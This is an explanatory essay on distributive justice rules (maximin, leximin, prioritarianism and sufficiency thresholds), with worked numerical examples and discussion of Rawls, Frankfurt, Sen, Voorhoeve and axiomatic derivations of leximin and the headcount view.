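# Sufficiency thresholds, maximin and leximin as protections for the worst off

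## The rules being compared, and one example that separates them

Maximin, leximin and sufficiency thresholds are rules for ranking the outcomes of decisions that affect many people. A government choosing between tax systems, or a hospital choosing how to spend its budget, will rarely find an option that is best for everybody. One option may make most people comfortable and leave a few in misery, while another spreads a smaller benefit more evenly. The most familiar rule is to choose the option with the largest sum of benefits, but a sum does not show how the people at the bottom fare. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules that protect those people, but they disagree about what the protection should be. Some want to raise the worst-off person as high as possible, some want to bring people up to a level that counts as enough, and some would guarantee everyone a minimum and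 then choose the largest total.

Versions of these ideas already shape policy. *Sufficientarianism* (Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani, 2022) cites two-tier health systems such as Canada's, where everyone has access to basic care and further treatment depends on additional insurance. It also cites the 1973 *Rodriguez* case, in which the United States Supreme Court let unequal school funding stand but acknowledged the importance of an "adequate" education for all pupils.

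### Welfare profiles and the Pareto principle

A welfare profile lists how well off each person is under an option, from worst off to best off. The profile (3, 9, 40) describes an option for three people in which the worst off is at 3 and the best off is at 40. In symbols, a profile for n people is u = (u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), with u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ. The numbers could also stand for income or for "capabilities", meaning what people are able to do and be, and writers disagree about which of these matters. Because the list is sorted by level, it doesn't record which person is at which level. A rule that uses only this list therefore treats two options as equally good when they differ only in who is at which level. Economists call this property anonymity, and all the rules below have it.

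Under the strong Pareto principle, as given by Blackorby and Bossert (2004) in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, one option is better than another if nobody is worse off under it and at least one person is better off. The weak form applies only when everybody gains. Neither form ranks the options when one person gains and another loses, and the rules start to differ in these cases.

### The rules

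The **utilitarian total** rule is to choose the option with the largest sum u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. A unit of welfare counts the same whoever receives it.

**Prioritarianism** also adds up people's welfare, but it gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. It applies a function g to each person's welfare and maximises the sum g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ), where g always rises but does so less and less steeply. It sets no threshold and gives no one absolute priority, so benefits to enough better-off people can still outweigh a benefit to someone at the bottom.

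**Maximin** chooses the option whose worst-off person is best off, meaning the one with the highest u₁. That level is the max-min value, the most that the decision-maker can guarantee to everyone at once. Nothing above the bottom place affects the ranking, so ties are common. **Leximin** breaks them by comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on. *Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) defines u as better than v if there is a place k such that uⱼ = vⱼ for every j below k, and uₖ > vₖ. Two options tie under leximin only if their sorted profiles are identical.

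Both rules owe much of their prominence to the philosopher John Rawls, although his own difference principle covers only social and economic inequalities, which must benefit the least advantaged group as much as possible, subject to equal basic liberties and fair opportunity. Rawls supported it with a thought experiment, the original position, in which free and equal people must agree on principles of justice for the society they will live in. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, hides their personal characteristics, their ideas of a good life and the historical circumstances of their society. Because they do not know what place in society they will have, they cannot tailor the principles to it. They do know general facts about psychology, economics and the other sciences, and that they have certain fundamental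 interests to protect. They choose from a list of the main conceptions of justice. The agreement is hypothetical and binds no one; Rawls used it to work out which principles are fair. The thought experiment does not settle which principle the parties would pick, and that became one of the main points of dispute.

**Threshold views**, or sufficientarianism, set a level t, the line, at which a person counts as having enough, and they give getting people to the line a special importance that benefits above it lack. Their modern form goes back to a 1987 essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. The line may be absolute, like the calories a person needs to stay alive, or relative, like a fraction of the median income. In *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, Timmer (2021) observes that a complete threshold view must specify where the line is, why reaching it is valuable, and how to allocate benefits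 above and below it. Threshold views divide over how to allocate benefits, and four versions matter here.

The headcount view maximises the number of people at or above the line, which is the number of places i with uᵢ ≥ t. Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, generalise it by replacing the line with a "sufficient set" of bundles of goods and counting the people whose bundle falls inside it. Having enough might then mean having both enough food and enough clean water, where no amount of one makes up for a lack of the other.

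A second version chooses the option with the smallest total shortfall, which is the sum of everyone's gaps. The gap is t − uᵢ for a person below the line and 0 for anyone at or above it. In *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026) discuss this rule alongside a related one that first minimises the largest gap, then the second largest, and so on, much as leximin works through welfare levels.

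On the absolute-priority threshold view, any benefit below the line outweighs every benefit above it. *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021) gives a two-step formula for this view. In its simplest form, the first step adds up g(uᵢ) − g(t) over the people below the line and ranks the option with the higher (less negative) sum as better. The second step applies only if the two options tie, and it compares the same sum for the people at or above the line. Below the line the function g bends downwards, as it does in prioritarianism, so a one-unit gain counts for more when it goes to someone far below the line than to someone just below it. If g were linear there, the first step would minimise the total shortfall.

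The shift view holds that our reasons to benefit people change at the sufficiency threshold but don't vanish above it. No single formula captures every version. A simple version counts each unit of welfare below the threshold w times, where w is greater than 1, and each unit above it once.

Last, a **floor constraint** requires that nobody fall below a set minimum f, and maximises another goal, usually the total, among the options that meet this requirement. When that goal is the total, the rule maximises u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ subject to u₁ ≥ f. An option either meets the floor or fails it, and the floor need not be the level that counts as enough on a threshold view. Timmer finds some form of social minimum in most versions of egalitarianism and prioritarianism, and in influential versions of utilitarianism and libertarianism.

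### Five options for three people

Suppose that three people will live with the result of a decision, that the line is at 10, and that five options are available.

| Option | Profile | Total | Worst off | People at or above 10 | Total shortfall from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 9, 40) | 52 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| B | (6, 6, 13) | 25 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| C | (6, 7, 11) | 24 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| D | (5, 9, 12) | 26 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
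| E | (0, 10, 10) | 20 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The Pareto principle doesn't rank any of these options above another, because none is at least as high as another in all three places. The utilitarian total ranks A first, with a sum of 52, twice that of the runner-up, D. The headcount view ranks E first, as the only option that brings two people to the line, and ranks the other four equal. Under maximin, B and C tie for first because the lowest place in each is 6. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest place, and ranks C first because it has 7 there and B has 6.

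The smallest total shortfall belongs to D. Its worst-off person is one unit lower than under B or C, but its middle person is only one unit short of the line. That result depends on every missing unit counting equally. Squaring each gap, so that deep shortfalls weigh more, gives 25 for C and 26 for D, and an absolute-priority view built that way picks C. So does the rule that starts with the largest single gap, which is 4 under C and 5 under D. (B ties with C on the largest gap and loses on the second.)

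Prioritarianism's choice depends on g. If g is the square root of welfare, it picks A, as the total does, because 40 is still large after taking the root. If g is minus one divided by welfare, which bends more sharply, it picks D, and if g is minus one divided by the square of welfare, it picks C. The simple version of the shift view similarly depends on how much a unit below the line counts. It picks A if that unit counts for less than 14 units above the line, and D if it counts for more.

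With a floor of 6, only B and C qualify, and the floor constraint selects B because its total is larger, 25 against 24. B and C have the same worst-off level, so leximin chooses between them by comparing the second worst off, while the floor constraint compares their totals. Any floor up to 3 leaves A as the choice, one above 3 and up to 5 selects D, and one above 5 and up to 6 selects B. No option meets a floor above 6, the max-min value, so a floor of 10 would require a fallback rule.

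### What each rule has to measure

All of these rules require comparing one person's welfare with another's. Blackorby and Bossert review the results that explain why, which descend from Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem. If a rule can use only each person's own ranking of the options, it cannot rank them completely and consistently while satisfying both anonymity and the weak Pareto principle. Measuring the size of each person's gains and losses does not help unless those amounts can also be compared between people. The rules differ in how much comparison between people they need.

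Maximin and leximin require only comparisons of levels, which show whether a person under one option is better or worse off than a person under another. The size of the difference doesn't matter. Suppose we know only that the best-off person under A is better off than anyone under the other options. Her level could then be 13.5 instead of 40. Leximin would still pick C, because no comparison of levels has changed, but A's total would fall to 25.5 and the utilitarian choice would change from A to D.

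Ranking options by total welfare requires comparing people's gains and losses on a scale where one unit means the same amount for everyone, but it doesn't require comparing their levels of welfare. Adding 100 to the same person's welfare under every option raises every total by 100 without changing their order, though it could easily change who counts as worst off.

Applying a threshold view requires knowing where each person stands relative to a fixed line. For the headcount view, we only need to know whether each person has enough, and Chambers and Ye show how close this brings it to leximin. If we write 1 for a person who has enough and 0 for one who does not, four of the five options become (0, 0, 1) and E becomes (0, 1, 1). Leximin also picks E when applied to these lists. It is difficult, however, to make "enough" mean the same thing for everybody. Alcantud and colleagues note how hard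 it is to define a level of utility that is comparable between people, and they assume in their own analysis that well-being is already on a common scale from 0 to 1. Basili and colleagues instead use capabilities whose levels an outsider can observe and verify.

Shortfall rules also require distances from the line. If D's worst-off person were at 3.5 rather than 5, the order of all the levels in the table and the headcounts would stay the same, but D's shortfall would rise from 6 to 7.5 and C would have the smallest. Basili and colleagues measure the distance by counting the steps between a person's capabilities and the nearest sufficient combination. To apply a floor constraint, we need to know whether each person reaches the floor, and then we need comparable gains and losses to find the largest total among the remaining options.

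Prioritarianism in its usual form needs the most information about welfare. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, point out that the standard version, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, requires a ratio scale, which has a meaningful zero point and lets us call one person twice as well off as another. Adding 10 to every number in the table shows why. The choices under the total, leximin and the threshold views (if the line moves up to 20) stay the same, but the prioritarian function that picked D, minus one divided by welfare, now picks A.

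## The case for ranking outcomes by the worst off: the difference principle and leximin

Of the five options in the example, leximin ranks C, (6, 7, 11), highest, while A, (3, 9, 40), has the highest utilitarian total. Moving from A to C raises the worst-off person by 3 and lowers the other two by a combined 31. Defenders of maximin or leximin have to explain why a gain at the bottom should outweigh losses of that size. Rawls's explanation starts from how societies distribute advantages. Economists later derived leximin from a short list of axioms, without any theory of society, and some philosophers have reached a similar view by asking how strongly each person could complain about an option.

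### Undeserved advantages and equal division

In *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), Rawls (1999) considers two weaker views before arriving at the difference principle. Under the first, which he calls the system of natural liberty, the law lets anyone compete for any position, and whatever distribution a free market then produces counts as just. People's shares therefore depend heavily on the family and class they started in. The second view, which he calls liberal, tries to remove that influence through fair equality of opportunity, which requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their class. Rawls thinks this is better but unstable, because it still lets income follow the "natural lottery" in talents, and nobody deserves their talents any more than they deserve their parents. Even the willingness to make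 an effort depends partly on a fortunate upbringing. Anyone who objects to the influence of class on people's shares therefore has the same reason to object to the influence of talent.

Rawls holds that the distribution of talents is a natural fact, neither just nor unjust, and that justice concerns what institutions do with it. He proposes that people regard this distribution as in some respects a common asset, without concluding that society should even out their abilities. The gifted may earn more than others, but only on terms that also improve the position of those who had less luck. In education, for example, the difference principle permits extra spending on the ablest pupils only if this improves the long-term prospects of the least favoured.

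If nobody has a prior claim to a larger share, equal division is the natural benchmark, and any departure from it must be acceptable to those who gain least. Rawls illustrates this with entrepreneurs and unskilled labourers. The better prospects of entrepreneurs may encourage innovation and make the economy more efficient, which would raise the prospects of labourers too. The inequality is just if reducing it would leave the labourers worse off. Rawls leaves open the factual question of whether real economies work like this.

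But many unequal arrangements might leave everyone better off than equal division would, so the benchmark alone doesn't show why society should choose the one that is best for the people at the bottom. Rawls answers by imagining a society with a more fortunate group and a less fortunate one. Society can maximise the prospects of only one group, and it clearly shouldn't be the more fortunate. The only alternative to maximising the prospects of the less fortunate is then to maximise some weighted average of the two. But giving any weight to the fortunate group's gains means valuing those gains for their own sake, which would "favor the more fortunate twice over" because luck has already benefited them. Rawls regards the difference principle as a form of reciprocity, because each group's advantages contribute to the other's.

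In *The Justification of Equality*, a 1977 lecture, Thomas Nagel doubted that the argument from undeserved talents supports this conclusion. "Arbitrary" might mean only that there is no reason for or against an inequality, in which case the inequality needs no justification. The argument works only for someone who already presumes that inequalities are objectionable. A utilitarian can also agree that nobody deserves their talents and still justify unequal shares on the grounds that they produce a larger sum of benefits. Nagel adds that if several departures from equality would benefit everyone, choosing the best one for the worst off takes a further egalitarian assumption. Rawls tries to supply that assumption with his point about favouring the fortunate twice over, but a utilitarian would reply that counting everyone's gains equally doesn't favour anyone.

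Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, shared Rawls's judgement that society's assets, including personal skills, form a common pool, but he thought Rawls took it so much for granted that he hardly argued for it. Many people believe instead that individuals are entitled to what they create, and Arrow reported considerable trouble persuading economics students that this entitlement was not self-evident. Rawls's answer to such claims is that people who do what a fair system promises to reward are entitled to the reward, but that entitlement depends on the system's rules, so it can't settle what the rules should be. This is a good reply to someone who appeals to earnings under existing institutions, but it is less effective against someone who thinks that people own the products of their work before any institutions exist.

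Criticism has also come from more demanding egalitarians. G. A. Cohen (1995) challenged the defence of inequality that Rawls suggested and Brian Barry elaborated. That defence had persuaded even many egalitarians because it didn't rely on anyone's deserts or entitlements. Cohen thought its appeal had helped drive an older, uncompromising egalitarianism out of political philosophy.

Rawls treated these considerations as preparation for his official argument, which starts from the original position and draws partly on a maximin rule for choice under uncertainty. He insisted that the difference principle does not depend on extreme aversion to risk. In the 1990 preface to the revised edition, he conceded that the case for the principle "is less evident" than the case for equal basic liberties and fair opportunity, and is unlikely ever to have the same force.

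### What the difference principle governs

The difference principle covers much less than maximin does. It applies to the basic structure of society, Rawls's term for the major political and economic institutions that shape people's prospects from birth. It isn't meant for dividing a particular stock of goods among particular people. Once just institutions are in place and people follow their rules, whatever distribution results is just. Rawls compares this to a series of fair bets, where the final holdings are fair whoever wins.

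The principle also compares representative members of broad social groups rather than individuals. Workers in one industry may lose from free trade, but their loss does not count against it if free trade is better for equal citizens or for the least advantaged group (though Rawls allows for measures to ease the loss). Nagel notes that because a group's prospects are an average, the number of people affected matters within a group, though not between groups. The principle favours making a thousand poor people somewhat better off over making two thousand middle-class people considerably better off. Who belongs to the least advantaged group therefore matters a great deal, and Rawls admitted he could define that group only roughly.

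Rawls measures each group's position by its share of primary goods, which are things that a rational person wants whatever else they want. He lists rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and a sense of one's own worth. He does not ask how much satisfaction people get from these goods. He assumes that people can adjust their aims to the means they can expect, and he thinks that citizens who disagree about what makes a life good could still accept a list of goods as a public standard. Measurement is also easier, because society needs to weigh the different goods against each other only for the least advantaged group, as long as the other groups clearly have more.

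The difference principle ranks below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, so a government can't restrict free speech, or close certain careers to some of its citizens, in order to raise the incomes of the poor.

### Whether everyone's prospects rise together

These limits matter for an objection that Rawls himself discusses. If only the prospects of the least advantaged count, whether the better off may gain a billion dollars could depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. In Arrow's medical version, maximin would apparently require society to provide procedures that could keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, even if paying for them reduced everyone else to poverty.

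Rawls replies that the principle is not meant for such abstract possibilities. In a society with equal liberties, open careers and a competitive economy, he expects large inequalities to shrink as more people acquire education and skills. The better off gain only in ways that help the worst off, for example by covering the costs of training, so the choice between a billion dollars and a penny doesn't arise. He accepts that this makes the principle depend on general facts about economics and psychology. He also acknowledges that utilitarians reply in much the same way to the charge that their view could permit slavery.

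Two conditions describe how the prospects of different groups move together. Inequalities are **chain-connected** if any advantage that raises the prospects of the lowest group also raises those of every group between the lowest and the highest. Prospects are **close-knit** if any change in one group's prospects changes those of every other group. Rawls thought that chain connection would often hold in a just society, but he didn't make the difference principle conditional on either.

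Suppose a society of three equal-sized groups can choose among four arrangements, each giving the most advantaged group more than the previous arrangement.

| Arrangement | Least advantaged | Middle | Most advantaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| P | 6 | 7 | 10 | 23 |
| Q | 8 | 10 | 16 | 34 |
| R | 7 | 11 | 24 | 42 |

Both conditions hold here. The middle group gains whenever the least advantaged gain, and a change in one group's prospects always changes the others'. The difference principle selects Q, where the least advantaged do best, and Rawls would call it perfectly just. The least advantaged do worse in P than in Q, but every inequality in P still helps them, so Rawls would call it "just throughout". R is unjust, because reducing the prospects of the most advantaged from 24 to 16 would raise those of the least advantaged from 7 to 8. Rawls considers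 it a greater fault to go past the point where the least advantaged do best, as R does, than to stop before it.

Arrow objected to this defence. He took Rawls to assume that the position of the worst off improves continuously as the better off gain, and found this plainly false, since a government can cut both welfare payments and taxes on high earners. He added that if it were true, everyone's satisfactions would rise together, and Rawls's distinction between maximin and maximising the sum of utilities would make no difference to policy.

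Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, replied that Arrow had confused chain connection with close-knitness and had overlooked Rawls's qualification that the worst off gain only up to a certain point. In the table, the difference principle and maximizing the total agree up to Q, because every group gains at each step. Past Q the bottom group loses while the total keeps rising, so maximizing the total selects R even though both conditions hold. Arrow's conclusion follows from the assumption he attributed to Rawls, that the worst off never stop gaining. But the weaker conditions Rawls defined allow the two rules to disagree and are consistent with Arrow's tax example, which takes place past the peak for the worst off.

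Shenoy and Martin also used chain connection to restate the difference principle in terms of equality. With two groups, the principle always selects the most equal Pareto-efficient arrangement, where efficient means that no group could gain without another losing. Among efficient arrangements, whatever raises the lower group must reduce the higher one, so the gap between them narrows. With three or more groups, this works only under chain connection. Suppose the society in the table could also choose S, with prospects of 7.5, 12 and 14. S is efficient, and the gap between its top and bottom groups is 6.5, compared with 8 in Q, so S is now the most equal efficient arrangement. The difference principle still selects Q. Chain connection fails here because moving from S to Q raises the bottom group but lowers the middle one. The restatement gives people who start from equal division a reason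 to accept the difference principle without any view about risk, but only in societies where chain connection holds.

### Hammond equity and the derivation of leximin

When close-knitness fails, some changes benefit other groups without affecting the least advantaged. For such cases Rawls described a "lexical" difference principle, which is leximin applied to social groups. He expected it would rarely be needed, but economists studied leximin as a rule for ranking any welfare profile, without Rawls's restrictions to institutions, groups and primary goods.

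The central axiom in this work is **Hammond equity**, which comes from the economist Peter Hammond. Suppose a change benefits one person, harms someone better off, and leaves everyone else's welfare the same. If the first person is still worse off than the second afterwards, the axiom implies that the change makes things no worse, however small the gain and however large the loss. For example, a gain of 0.1 units of welfare is enough to justify a loss of 50.

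Together with the strong Pareto principle, this is enough to rank C above D in the original example. We get from D to C in three steps.

1. From (5, 9, 12) to (5.5, 9, 11). The worst-off person gains 0.5 and the best-off person loses 1, so by Hammond equity the new profile is no worse.
2. From (5.5, 9, 11) to (5.9, 6.5, 11). The worst-off person gains another 0.4 and the middle person loses 2.5. Their order doesn't change, so by Hammond equity the new profile is again no worse.
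3. From (5.9, 6.5, 11) to (6, 7, 11). Two people gain and nobody loses, so by strong Pareto the new profile is better.

If the ranking is transitive, C is better than D. The total has dropped from 26 to 24, but none of the steps depended on the total. The same method works for any two profiles that differ under leximin. At the first place where they differ, we divide that person's gain into small instalments and use one to offset the loss of each better-off person who loses. The Pareto principle then covers any remaining gains.

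The strong Pareto principle also separates leximin from maximin. Strong Pareto ranks (6, 7, 20) above (6, 7, 11), but maximin ranks the two equally because the lowest value in both is 6. The economist Amartya Sen notes in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* that maximin can violate the Pareto principle in this way and leximin cannot. If some people gain and nobody loses, at least one place in the sorted profile goes up and none goes down, so the first difference between the profiles, which decides the leximin ranking, must favour the change.

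d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, showed that leximin is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. They consider a planner who must rank at least three options completely and transitively, whatever people's welfare levels turn out to be. The axioms are:

- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The ranking of two options depends only on people's welfare under those two options.
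- **Strong Pareto.**
- **Anonymity.** Exchanging welfare levels between people, in the same way under every option, does not affect the ranking.
- **Extremist equity.** Suppose that i is worse off than j under both x and y, i does better under x, j does better under y, and everyone else is equally well off under both. Then x is strictly better than y. In symbols, the condition is yᵢ < xᵢ < xⱼ < yⱼ.

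The last axiom, which they named themselves, is slightly stronger than Hammond's, which requires only that x be no worse. Combined with strong Pareto, though, Hammond's axiom also implies that x is better. Strong Pareto played the same role in the last step from D to C.

Extremist equity assumes much of what a critic of leximin would deny, so d'Aspremont and Gevers also derived leximin from other axioms. Suppose the planner can compare levels of welfare between people but not the sizes of gains and losses, and that people whose welfare is the same under every option have no influence on the ranking. The planner then cannot tell a large loss from a small one, and so has no basis for treating one conflict between a worse-off and a better-off person differently from another. Given the first three axioms, the planner must settle all of these conflicts in favour of the worse-off person or all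 of them in favour of the better-off person. Always favouring the better-off person gives "leximax", which starts from the top of the profile and works down, so ruling out leximax leaves only leximin.

This argument shows that leximin makes good use of limited information, but not that the worse-off person's gain matters more when we can measure both gain and loss. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved a parallel result for the utilitarian total, which follows from the same first three axioms if the planner can compare gains and losses but not levels. They thought that once we allow comparisons between people, it is most natural to allow comparisons of both levels and gains and losses. Sen similarly finds Hammond equity for two people persuasive if we can say only who is worse off. If we know that the better-off person would lose a great deal and the worse-off person would gain very little, he sees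 a reasonable case for the option that Hammond equity rejects.

### From two people to a billion

Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proved that leximin follows from Hammond equity for two people under fairly general conditions, even for large populations. A rule must follow leximin in all cases if it uses leximin to settle every conflict between two people when everyone else is indifferent, handles every possible combination of welfare levels, and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

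Sen considered this step the least acceptable part of leximin. He wrote that it might be reasonable to let the worse-off of two people have their way, but he doubted that one person should prevail in a population of a billion when everyone else would be better off under a different option. He traced the result to the seemingly harmless assumption that indifferent people should not affect the ranking. Under that assumption, the derivation of C can use any number of instalments. Each of a billion better-off people can suffer a large loss that is outweighed by a billionth of one person's gain. No step involves a conflict between more than two people, but together the steps impose one person's preference on everybody else. Sen still thought that the two-person case counted against utilitarianism, which can side with the better-off person.

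The step also uses (5.9, 6.5, 11) to rank C and D, even though society may never have been able to choose that profile. It can do so because the rule has to rank every conceivable profile. Rawls defended the difference principle against the billion-dollar objection by denying that such possibilities arise in a just society. That defence isn't available for leximin as a general rule, because the theorems that support leximin assume that every possibility counts.

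### The argument from complaints

Another defense of priority for the worst off starts from individual objections and doesn't rely on institutions or imaginary profiles. When interests conflict, no option is fully acceptable to everyone, but we can ask how strongly each person could object to each option from their own point of view. Nagel suggests choosing the option that is "least unacceptable to the person to whom it is most unacceptable". Any other option would be harder for someone to accept than this one is for anyone. This method compares individuals one pair at a time, and many small objections never add up to a large one.

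Nagel imagines a parent with two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment and schooling, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would have a much more enjoyable life. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel thinks it is still more urgent to help the disabled child, though other considerations may outweigh this urgency. He also thinks the urgency would be just as great if the family had another healthy child who would benefit from the suburb.

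Whether this reasoning supports leximin depends on what makes a complaint strong. If a complaint's strength depends only on how badly off the person would be, making the strongest complaint as weak as possible is the same as maximin. Doing the same for the second strongest complaint, then the third, and so on gives leximin. But people also complain about how much they stand to lose. Nagel found it "not especially plausible" to rank every improvement for a worse-off person above every improvement for a better-off one, and preferred to treat large benefits to people somewhat better off as more urgent than very small benefits to people worse off.

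Alex Voorhoeve's *Should Losses Count?* develops a version in which both matter, called the Complaint Model. It is based on T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. In the main example, a council can either improve a park where Bob walks his dog or remove a wall that blocks Ann's view of the ocean. With the park improved, Ann's welfare is 49 and Bob's is 52. With the wall removed, Ann's is 79 and Bob's is 48. Leximin favors the park because the lowest welfare level is then 49 instead of 48, even though Ann is 30 units worse off than she would be with the wall removed and Bob is only 4 units better off.

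To measure complaints, Voorhoeve first converts welfare into "moral value", which rises more slowly as people become better off. He illustrates this with the square root. A person's complaint against an option is the moral value they would lose by not getting the option that is best for them. Ann's complaint against the park is 1.9, and Bob's complaint against removing the wall is only 0.3, so the council should remove the wall. If Bob is instead much worse off, at 4 with the park and 0 without it, his complaint rises to 2.0, which is stronger than Ann's even though he still stands to lose only 4 units. The model now ranks the options as leximin does.

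The Complaint Model also differs from prioritarianism in the choice between C and D. Suppose each person occupies the same place under both options, and moral value is minus one divided by welfare. The worst-off person's complaint against D is 1/5 − 1/6, or about 0.033. Against C, the middle person has a complaint of about 0.032 and the best-off person one of about 0.008. The strongest single complaint is against D, so the model ranks C higher, as leximin does. Prioritarianism with the same function ranks D higher, because the two complaints against C add up to about 0.039. If moral value is instead the square root of welfare, the middle person's complaint is the strongest of the three, and the Complaint Model ranks D higher too.

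Once losses count, the ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available. The economist Bertil Tungodden objected that this makes the model intransitive. Voorhoeve discusses a case in which the options, measured in moral value for Ann, Bob and Charlize respectively, are (8, 4, 4), (6, 6.5, 5) and (4.5, 7, 7). In pairwise choices the model ranks (6, 6.5, 5) above (8, 4, 4) and (4.5, 7, 7) above (6, 6.5, 5). But it also ranks (8, 4, 4) above (4.5, 7, 7), because Ann would lose 3.5 under (4.5, 7, 7), while Bob and Charlize would each lose 3 under (8, 4, 4). Voorhoeve replies that if losses matter morally, the same distribution is a different alternative when it involves different losses, so there is no real violation of transitivity. He grants that the model is inconvenient, since removing an option that nobody chose can change the choice among the rest. Leximin avoids this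 problem because it depends only on the levels in each profile.

Voorhoeve rejects the Complaint Model for another reason. He imagines 900 people around the coast of an island who have a disease that worsens steadily and kills after 1,000 days. A treatment stops the decline but doesn't reverse it, and each day of delay matters equally. A vehicle carrying the treatment can take one of two routes. On the first, it reaches one person a day, from day 1 to day 900. On the second, it reaches the 900th person on day 2 and everyone else two days later than on the first route, so the last person treated waits until day 901.

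The 900th person would lose 898 days on the first route, and nobody would lose more than two days on the second, so the Complaint Model selects the second route. But when the waiting times are ranked from shortest to longest, they run from 1 to 900 days on the first route and from 2 to 901 on the second. Every position, including the worst-off position, is a day worse on the second route, so leximin selects the first. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to protect the worst off by minimising the strongest complaint, but it is no reason to prefer leximin to the utilitarian total or prioritarianism, which also select the first route.

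## The case for a threshold: everyone should have enough

Leximin gives priority to the worst-off person however well that person is doing. It ranks (91, 91, 91) above (90, 95, 99), even if everyone is flourishing under both. Harry Frankfurt thought it was a mistake to focus on who has less than whom. In his 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, he argued that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, and that how people compare with one another has no importance in itself.

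### Enough instead of equal shares

Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, with only forty units available. Equal shares would give everyone four units, and all ten would die. Giving five units each to eight people would save them. Frankfurt concluded that when there isn't enough for everyone, as many people as possible should have enough. He thought the example also counts against the principle that inequality is acceptable only when it benefits the worst off, because the two people who die gain nothing from the survival of the other eight.

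Whether this example counts against maximin and leximin depends on what we measure. If we measure units of supply, equal shares raise the lowest level from 0 to 4, so both rules choose equal shares and everyone dies. If we measure welfare, and death is equally bad for everyone, the lowest level is the same under both plans. Maximin then ranks the plans equally, and leximin favours saving the eight. Some threshold rules also go wrong when applied to supplies. The total shortfall is 10 units under both plans (ten gaps of one unit, or two gaps of five), but the sum of the squared gaps is 10 with equal shares and 50 if eight people survive, so a planner who minimised squared gaps would let everyone die. The example is a strong argument against equal shares of a scarce resource, but a weak one against leximin as a rule about welfare.

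Frankfurt also had a more general complaint about egalitarianism, directed mainly at equality of money. In his view, a person has enough money if he is content, or could reasonably be content, with no more than he has. Frankfurt called worrying about equality for its own sake alienating, because a person who looks at what others have is distracted from finding out what he himself cares about. In a later work that Alcantud and colleagues quote, he wrote that "the evil lies simply in the unmistakable fact that bad lives are bad". On this view, a poor person's hardship would be just as serious if nobody else were rich. Basili and colleagues point out that Frankfurt could still support policies that reduce inequality if they served some other goal.

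### The positive and negative theses

In a 2007 article, the philosopher Paula Casal divided the threshold view into two claims. The positive thesis is that it is important for people to live above the line, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that certain further requirements about distribution do not matter once people have enough. According to Basili and colleagues, almost all defenders of threshold views accept the positive thesis, and many also accept the negative one.

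Frankfurt accepted both. In 1987 he wrote that differences among people who all have enough were "of no moral consequence". By *On Inequality* (2015), he had softened this to "no special or deliberate concern".

Read strictly, the negative thesis implies that all profiles in which everyone has enough are equally good. If the threshold is 10, then (10, 10, 10) is as good as (10, 50, 90). On a weaker reading, extra welfare above the threshold still makes an outcome better, but it doesn't matter who gets it. In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, Shields (2012) drops the negative thesis and argues instead that our reasons for benefiting people change once they have enough.

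The positive thesis is also ambiguous. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, observes that priority could go to any benefit for a person below the line, or only to benefits that lift a person over it. These readings have different implications when we can either help someone far below the line who still won't reach it, or lift someone just below the line over it.

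Timmer proposes a definition that covers all these variants. Threshold views hold that benefits in some ranges have priority over benefits in others for non-instrumental reasons, that at least two of these ranges lie on a single scale, and that the lower range has priority. This definition excludes Rawls's theory, which ranks liberties above income but treats them as different goods with separate scales. It also excludes prioritarianism, which uses one scale but doesn't divide it into ranges.

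### Counting the people who have enough

The headcount view turns Frankfurt's response to scarcity into a general rule. Shields lists Frankfurt, John Roemer, Dale Dorsey and Edward Page as advocates. In Dorsey's version, an outcome is better if more people reach a basic minimum, regardless of the distribution above and below it. Among the five options in the original example, the rule selects E, even though E leaves one person at 0.

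Alcantud and colleagues set out to find which ethical principles add up to this rule. They measure welfare on a scale from 0 to 1 and show that the headcount rule is the only complete and transitive ranking that satisfies four axioms:

- **Monotonicity.** If nobody is worse off under u than under v, then u is at least as good as v.
- **Separability.** A person whose welfare is the same under both options has no influence on how they rank.
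- **Prioritarian threshold.** There is a level between 0 and 1 such that having everyone at that level is better than having one person below it and all the others at some common level, however high.
- **Absolute individual improvement.** Suppose u is better than v. If we raise one person under u to 1, then u remains at least as good as v, even if we also change that person's welfare under v.

Leximin satisfies the first three conditions, and it satisfies the third at every level between 0 and 1, but it fails the fourth, absolute individual improvement. Leximin ranks (0.4, 0.4) above (0.6, 0). Moving the second person to 1 in the first profile and to 0.6 in the second gives (0.4, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), and leximin prefers (0.6, 0.6). Absolute individual improvement rules out this reversal. It also rules out two lines, one at 0.4 and one at 0.6. The line at 0.4 would make (0.4, 0.4) better than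 (0.6, 0), so (0.4, 1) would have to be at least as good as (0.6, 0.6), but the line at 0.6 would make (0.6, 0.6) better.

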